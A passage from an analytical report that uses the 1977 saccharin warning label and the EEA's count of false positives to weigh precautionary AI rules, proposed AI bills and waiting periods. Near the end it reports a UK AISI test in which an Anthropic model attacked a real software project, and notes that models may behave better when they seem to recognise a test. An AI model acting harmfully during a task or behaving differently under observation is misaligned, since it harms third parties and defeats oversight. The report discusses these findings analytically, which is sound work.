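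They also suspect that some companies manufacture doubt and complain of over-regulation to protect their products. That certainly happens, but saccharin fits the argument poorly, because the diet food industry campaigned hard against the ban and the danger turned out not to apply to people. A well-funded campaign against a rule is not much evidence either way about the risk.

The count does weaken the critics' case. Their examples of needless alarm included the destruction of the ozone layer and secondhand smoke as a cause of lung cancer. Critics who looked for regulatory mistakes and chose these either had trouble finding real ones or did not look very carefully.

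### The standard of proof and Cox's objection

Showing that a substance is harmless is much harder than failing to show that it is harmful. Hansen and Tickner note that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for those that are probably not carcinogenic to people, and it was not saccharin. By that standard, even saccharin would not have counted as a false positive. Hansen and Tickner require less evidence, but their threshold still has a large effect on the result, since it leaves 32 cases unsettled. The resolved cases consist of 28 real risks and four false positives, so one in eight was a false positive.

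Saccharin's own history shows that an error can go uncounted for a long time under this threshold. The same count made in 1990, when the cancer agency still classed saccharin as possibly carcinogenic to people, would almost certainly have put it among the unsettled cases, where cyclamate is now. The FDA's 1969 ban on cyclamate did take effect. Many later long-term animal tests found no cancer, although studies of a chemical that the body makes from cyclamate were less conclusive. If cyclamate is harmless, its ban was a more serious false positive than the saccharin label, but it is not among the four.

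This does not mean the threshold is too high, because a looser definition, under which a rule was mistaken whenever nobody had proved harm, would count every unresolved danger as a regulatory error. But an unsettled case is not evidence for either side, and Hansen and Tickner are too quick to treat all 84 rejected cases as "mistaken" false positives.

Hansen and Tickner's definition also leaves out part of the original complaint, since critics of precaution object to the over-regulation of minor risks as well as to the regulation of nonexistent ones. Under the definition, a severe rule against a tiny but real risk can never be a false positive. The National Academies pointed out, in a discussion of the social costs of error, that real problems are seldom as black and white as a choice between carcinogen and non-carcinogen.

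In *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) criticized the classification on different grounds. He thought testing how often precaution produces false alarms was an excellent idea, but he objected that Hansen and colleagues had labeled many highly uncertain risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm. He said they had counted a risk as real because scientists knew of no safe threshold, a study claimed a statistical association, or regulators had made deliberately pessimistic assumptions about exposure. He argued that these criteria could make even a nonexistent risk look real, which might explain why they had found so few false positives.

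In 1977 saccharin had no known safe dose and a reported association with bladder cancer in men, so a reviewer using those criteria could have called it a real risk.

Still, Cox's objection weakens the count of 28 real risks more than the count of four false positives. A lack of demonstrated harm does not establish with high confidence that there is none, so most of the cases he had in mind would probably move to the unsettled category. They would no longer count against the critics, but they would not prove them right either.

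Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner replied in the same issue of the journal, and in 2013 Hansen and Tickner returned to the problem of subjectivity. They accepted that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, and said they had made their method as transparent as possible so that others could repeat it. They remained confident in the main finding because of the large number of cases. A large number helps if the errors are random, because some will cancel out, but not if the criteria consistently favor calling a risk real, as Cox charged.

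The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of European precautionary policy, made a similar complaint in a commentary published by the Cambridge Network, calling the 67 percent threshold a subjective judgment. That criticism is reasonable, since Hansen and Tickner give no procedure for turning a body of evidence into a percentage. But the commentary also wrongly accused them of treating the MMR vaccine as an open question. They list it as an unregulated alarm and report that large studies found no link with autism.

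### Whether the label spurred new sweeteners

Hansen and Tickner argue that all four false positives encouraged innovation. They think strict rules can displace an established technology and make room for new ones. They say saccharin had been a major deterrent to developing other, more expensive calorie-free sweeteners.

The 1977 label is a poor example of this, because it left saccharin on sale and any new sweetener still had to compete with it. The timing is also wrong, because companies had asked the FDA to clear at least four sweeteners before Congress required the label: aspartame, a compound derived from citrus rind, an extract of a West African berry, and cyclamate, which one of its makers wanted to bring back. According to the GAO, G. D. Searle submitted its petition for aspartame in February 1973, more than four years before the saccharin fight.

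Regulatory caution, rather than a lack of commercial interest, kept aspartame off the market. The FDA approved it for certain foods in July 1974, then suspended the approval in December 1975 after objectors raised the possibility of brain damage in children and investigators found problems in the records of the animal studies. The suspension delayed the substitute that might have made a saccharin ban tolerable. Earlier action, such as the cyclamate ban, may have encouraged companies to look for new sweeteners, and the threat to saccharin may have given Searle another reason to persist, but neither would be an effect of the warning label.

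The claim that the case stimulated research is stronger. Saccharin became one of the most heavily tested substances in the food supply, and the work taught scientists a good deal about how rat tumors can be a poor guide to human risk. But Congress could have ordered the studies without requiring a warning, and Hansen and Tickner themselves do not count research as a regulatory measure.

### What the label cost

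The best evidence on the label's cost in lost sales comes from *Evaluating the Life Cycle of a Product Warning* (Orwin, Schucker and Stokes, 1984), a study of diet soft drinks by researchers at the General Accounting Office and the FDA. They used a statistical model that predicts sales from past sales, and they modeled prices and publicity separately to avoid attributing those effects to the label. They found a small but statistically significant drop in sales that began abruptly and had not faded by the end of their data.

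A reader's 1979 letter to the magazine *Regulation*, now in the Cato Institute's archive, claimed that most consumers seemed to ignore the warning and that sales of artificially sweetened products were continuing at their level before the proposed ban. Both this claim and the model's result can be true, because the model compares sales with what they would have been without the label. In a growing market, a warning can reduce sales relative to that baseline without causing an overall decline.

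The letter also described a harm that would not appear in sales figures. Saccharin and cigarettes were the only products that had to carry warnings of this kind, and the writer thought it misleading to treat such unequal risks alike. If shoppers learned from the saccharin label to ignore warnings in general, the harm could have extended well beyond diet soda, although it would be very hard to measure.

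Hansen and Tickner describe the harm from the four false positives as mainly economic, apart from the deaths and injuries that followed the swine flu vaccinations. They give no figure for what manufacturers and stores spent on the saccharin warnings. It is also unclear what people drank instead of diet soda. Those who went back to sugary drinks may have been worse off for heeding the label, though those who switched to water lost little.

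## What the case can say about precautionary AI rules

People debating AI regulation have looked to several older technologies for guidance. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) and Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* consider what AI regulators could learn from the FDA's practice of approving products before sale. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026) examines the safety and food laws of the Industrial Revolution. Nobody appears to have applied the saccharin fight, the Delaney clause or the EEA's count of false positives to AI before this report.

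### The dispute over acting early

The International Center for Law & Economics, a research organization, argued in comments to the White House's science and technology office that agencies should apply existing laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety to AI, and gather evidence before anyone writes special rules. Waiting has what economists call option value. A regulator that waits can still act later with better information, but it may be unable to undo the harm from a premature rule.

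ICLE's model is the regulation of commercial spaceflight. In 2004 Congress barred the Federal Aviation Administration from regulating the safety of people aboard private spacecraft unless a serious incident occurred, though companies had to warn passengers of the risks in writing. ICLE credits the law with helping the industry develop reusable rockets and private space stations.

Congress treated saccharin in much the same way in 1977, with a moratorium, a warning and an order for studies. Waiting looks like a success because the evidence eventually favored saccharin, but Congress could not have known in 1977 that it would. If the FDA's estimate of 1,200 bladder cancers a year had been right, saccharin would have caused about 26,000 cases in the 22 years before the International Agency for Research on Cancer changed its verdict.

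Bronwyn Howell of the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank, worries that regulators will guard against the wrong danger. In AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), Howell argues that current risk rules suit older "big data" systems but fit large language models badly. An earlier AEI post, *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* (2024), gives the example of laws requiring a man with a red flag to walk ahead of every motor car. Lawmakers had runaway horses in mind, but cars were easier to control.

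The FDA made a similar mistake with saccharin when it applied a straight-line method, better suited to substances that damage DNA, to one that does not. Howell proposes regulating particular uses of AI case by case. That would deal poorly with dangers that come from the model itself, such as its evading its developer's controls.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), by Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, responds to the case for waiting. It argues that too high a standard of evidence leads governments to neglect some risks altogether, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more evidence to delay regulation. Saccharin fits that history poorly, because later evidence supported the industry's position.

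Their main proposal is still consistent with the saccharin case. They want governments to start with rules that make AI risks easier to identify and study, and Congress did something like this when it ordered research on saccharin. ICLE also wants more evidence, but disagrees with them about whether the law should force companies to supply it and how much risk the public should bear in the meantime. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review that many governments support, calls the problem an "evidence dilemma" because early rules may prove useless or harmful, but waiting for firm evidence may leave society unprotected. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) goes further and argues that states already have an international obligation to regulate AI.

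The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has a more basic objection to the precautionary principle. In its strong form, the principle requires regulators to block anything that might cause serious harm until someone shows it to be safe. But blocking a product can also cause serious harm. A saccharin ban, for example, might have sent dieters back to sugar. The principle therefore forbids both action and inaction. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, cites Sunstein's warning about this "paralysing effect". The Delaney clause didn't paralyze regulators, but only because it kept the FDA from considering the harm a ban might cause.

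The same problem arises with AI, where strong precaution rules out both stopping development and continuing it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) opposes stopping, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful systems first and partly because people would lose AI's benefits. Dario Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but the possible harms are real. Someone who fears losing control of AI can point to equally serious harms from going ahead.

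The weaker form of the precautionary principle, which only rules out uncertainty as an excuse for delay, avoids Sunstein's objection but gives regulators no rule for when to act. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that weak forms of precaution and the rival innovation principle are compatible as long as regulators estimate the harm from both possible mistakes, restricting something safe and allowing something dangerous.

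### When a precautionary rule is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that a harm is real, *L* the loss that a rule would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the rule. The rule averts an expected loss of *pL*, so it is worth having when *pL* > *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

If a loss would be 20 times the cost of the precaution, a regulator should act once the probability of the loss exceeds 5 percent. The threshold rises to 50 percent if the loss would be only twice the cost. A regulator will usually act too late by insisting on proof in the first case and do more harm than good by acting on a faint suspicion in the second.

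Few rules prevent all of the harm. If a rule averts only a fraction *e* of the loss, the threshold rises to *C*/(*eL*). Reversibility lowers it. Suppose the government withdraws a mistaken rule after it has imposed only a fraction *k* of its full cost. The expected cost is then *pC* + (1 − *p*)*kC*, and the threshold becomes

*p* > *kC* / (*eL* − (1 − *k*)*C*).

The table shows how much these changes matter.

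| Rule | Threshold if *L* = 20*C* | Threshold if *L* = 2*C* |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fully effective, never withdrawn | 5% | 50% |
| Half effective, never withdrawn | 10% | Never worth more than its cost |
| Fully effective, withdrawn after a tenth of its cost if mistaken | 0.5% | 9% |
| Half effective, withdrawn after a tenth of its cost if mistaken | 1.1% | Never worth more than its cost |

The harm can be reversible too, and ICLE's argument is strongest when it is. If a regulator could still avert 90 percent of the loss by acting later, acting now would avert only the remaining 10 percent. With *L* at 20 times *C*, and the cost of the rule unchanged, the threshold would rise from 5 to 50 percent. If the harm is an irreversible catastrophe, acting later would avert none of the loss and the threshold would stay at 5 percent.

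*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives another reason to expect some AI rules to have low thresholds. The burden of early steps, such as adding guardrails after testers find a problem, often grows linearly, while harm in a complex system can compound. This reasoning applies better to guardrails than to bans, whose burden may also compound.

A milder rule may need as much evidence as a stricter one. The saccharin label cost far less than a ban would have, but it also changed people's behavior far less. With a fiftieth of the ban's cost and a fiftieth of its effect, the label would have needed evidence just as strong. The best argument for the label over the ban was that the government could, in principle, withdraw it easily.

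The rule is only as reliable as the estimates used in it. The 1977 estimates of saccharin's toll differed by a factor of a thousand, and that much variation in *L* changes the threshold by the same factor, for example from 0.05 to 50 percent. The range is even wider for AI, because counting human extinction as the loss can justify almost any rule at almost any probability, while counting only harms that have already happened can justify very few. The EEA's count of critics' complaints can't be used as an estimate of *p* either.

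### What sets off a rule

Recent American proposals on AI have very different triggers. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill's official summary defines superintelligence as AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to reach that level. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. The magazine Reason reported in November that the ban extends to systems with listed "precursor" traits.

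Anthropic was meanwhile circulating its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published in October 2026. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape from its developer's controls. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would decide "without deference" to the department or to outside evaluators.

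| | Delaney clause | Superintelligence ban | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The additive induces cancer in people or animals | The system has certain capabilities | The model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Who decides | The FDA | A new federal agency | A federal court |
| Does the decision-maker weigh the harm of blocking? | No | The summary provides for no such weighing | Yes |

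The superintelligence ban most resembles the Delaney clause, because a hazard alone is enough to trigger it. It is stricter in that the FDA had to wait until a test animal developed cancer, while the ban would apply before anyone had seen a system do harm. That makes sense if the harm would be irreversible, since a regulator could not act afterward.

The definition is hard to apply because, while pathologists can count tumors, there is no agreed way to decide when an AI system matches people across a broad range of tasks. Reason warned in a headline that the bill would criminalize today's AI. If regulators read it that way, they would take away products people already use and leave nothing comparable in their place. Congress faced that situation in 1977 and overrode the FDA within months.

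Saccharin would almost certainly not have met a trigger like the one in Anthropic's draft. The FDA's estimate was well above 50 people a year, but a disease that develops over decades is hardly imminent. A judge who owed the FDA no deference would also have had to choose among estimates that differed widely. The government would have lost, which in hindsight would have been right. It would probably also have lost a case against asbestos, which harms people just as slowly. An imminence test is defensible because the draft addresses sudden catastrophes, but by the time a danger is imminent, there may be no time for a court case.

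The draft also requires the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the court does not have to consider the harm of leaving the model alone. This is nearly the reverse of the Delaney clause. The objection is slightly overstated, because a court could not reach that stage without finding a risk of great harm, but the draft does favor release. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied to the criticism that the draft did not include everything the company wanted in law.

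Amodei's November plan is less lenient. According to Parekh's (2026) newsletter post *AI*, it would let the government or licensed testers block both releases and internal training. It would use capability thresholds to hold back models whose safety had not kept pace with their abilities. Because this trigger depends on safeguards as well as capabilities, a company could respond by improving its safeguards. The Delaney clause gave saccharin manufacturers no such option, because no change in how they used saccharin could alter the results of the rat studies.

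### What a test can show

In October 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, about a cybersecurity test that July in which an Anthropic model took harmful action against a real software project. The institute had given the model internet access and run the test with its cyber safeguards off. It found that no harm had resulted, then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had acted this way.

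A test designed to make an AI model misbehave, like an experiment that feeds rats a diet of 5 percent saccharin, shows what can happen under conditions chosen to bring out a problem. It does not show how often the problem will occur in ordinary use. If people run *N* sessions with a model, a fraction *f* of them resemble the test, and the model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of those, the expected number of incidents is *N* × *f* × *r*. The test measures only *r*. Suppose *r* is 10 percent and *N* is a billion. The expected number of incidents is one if one session in 100 million resembles the test, and 1,000 if one in 100,000 does. The estimate depends on a guess about *f* as much as the 1977 estimates of saccharin's risk depended on a guess about the dose curve.

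AI testers have some advantages over toxicologists. They can test the same model that the public will use, so they do not have to extrapolate between species, and they can repeat a scenario many times in a few days. They can also change one condition at a time, as Samuel Cohen's team did when it made the rats' urine acidic. In some replays, the institute told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. The attacks did not become less frequent, which counts against the reassuring explanation that the model had thought the target was part of an exercise.

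But unlike rats, AI models may change their behavior in response to signs that they are being tested. Newer Anthropic models attacked less often in the replays, and their outputs also included more statements that they were being tested. The improvement could be real, or it could have occurred because the situation looked like a test. High-dose animal tests mostly risk exaggerating a danger to people, but a contrived AI test can also conceal one, so a clean result is less reassuring than it looks.

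### When a rule ends

Congress kept extending the saccharin moratorium, and the warning label lasted nine years longer than the proposed ban. ICLE wants AI rules to have expiry dates and compulsory reviews, which might have ended the label sooner. But expiry dates don't guarantee a decision, because Congress can keep postponing them. ICLE's own example is the 2004 spaceflight law, which set an eight-year limit on a ban on safety rules, and Congress later extended that limit too.

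Amodei proposes a much shorter delay. A company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. The delay is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an increasing pace. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026), Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself and may lengthen it. Safety and security researchers can use the model during the wait.

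Unlike the saccharin moratorium, which delayed a rule while scientists studied the product, the waiting period delays one use of a product. The waiting period ends automatically, so it can't linger as the saccharin label did, but it may end before testers have an answer. In 1977, Congress set a 15-month deadline for the food policy study alone.

The wait may not slow progress much either. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested it in a forecasting group's model of AI progress. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days, far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei hoped pacing might provide. These figures depend heavily on the forecasting model. The modeled delays are short because researchers keep working with the previous system during each wait, and that system is only slightly less capable.

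AI companies can tolerate the wait because they have a substitute, as soft drink makers did when cyclamate was banned. The AI companies' substitute is so good that the rule achieves little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström supposes that six more generations of models might be enough to reach a critical level once self-improvement takes off. A 14-day wait for each generation would total 84 days.

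Another of Anthropic's measures has a better ending condition. The company postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and has said it will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. The end of the delay therefore depends on evidence as well as a date. However, Anthropic would judge its own progress, and it loses money while it waits. A law could give the decision to someone else and require published reasons for ending or extending the delay.

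### Where the analogy breaks down

Scientists could add to the evidence on saccharin for half a century because the molecule stayed the same from the Canadian rat studies of the 1970s to the European Food Safety Authority's review in 2024. AI developers, however, replace their models within months, and a finding about one model may not hold for the next. Carpenter and Ezell cite the difficulty of defining the regulated product as one reason FDA-style approval fits advanced AI poorly. An AI regulator will rarely have time to settle the facts about any one model, so it may have to rely on testing methods that carry over from model to model.

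The possible harm from saccharin was also bounded, even on the highest estimate, and the government could have stopped further exposure by taking the sweetener off sale. An AI system that escaped its developer's control might be impossible to remove. The possible benefits of AI are larger too. Losing saccharin would have inconvenienced dieters and diabetics, but a long halt to AI could delay medical treatments that would save many lives. Since *L* and *C* both grow, the threshold *C*/*L* could be higher or lower than it was for saccharin, and we can't tell which from this case.

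People now judge the saccharin ban knowing that saccharin was later cleared, but that outcome doesn't show how likely a particular AI danger is. A successful permanent ban on superintelligence would also prevent anyone from gathering the kind of evidence that cleared saccharin, so if superintelligence would have been safe, people might never find out.
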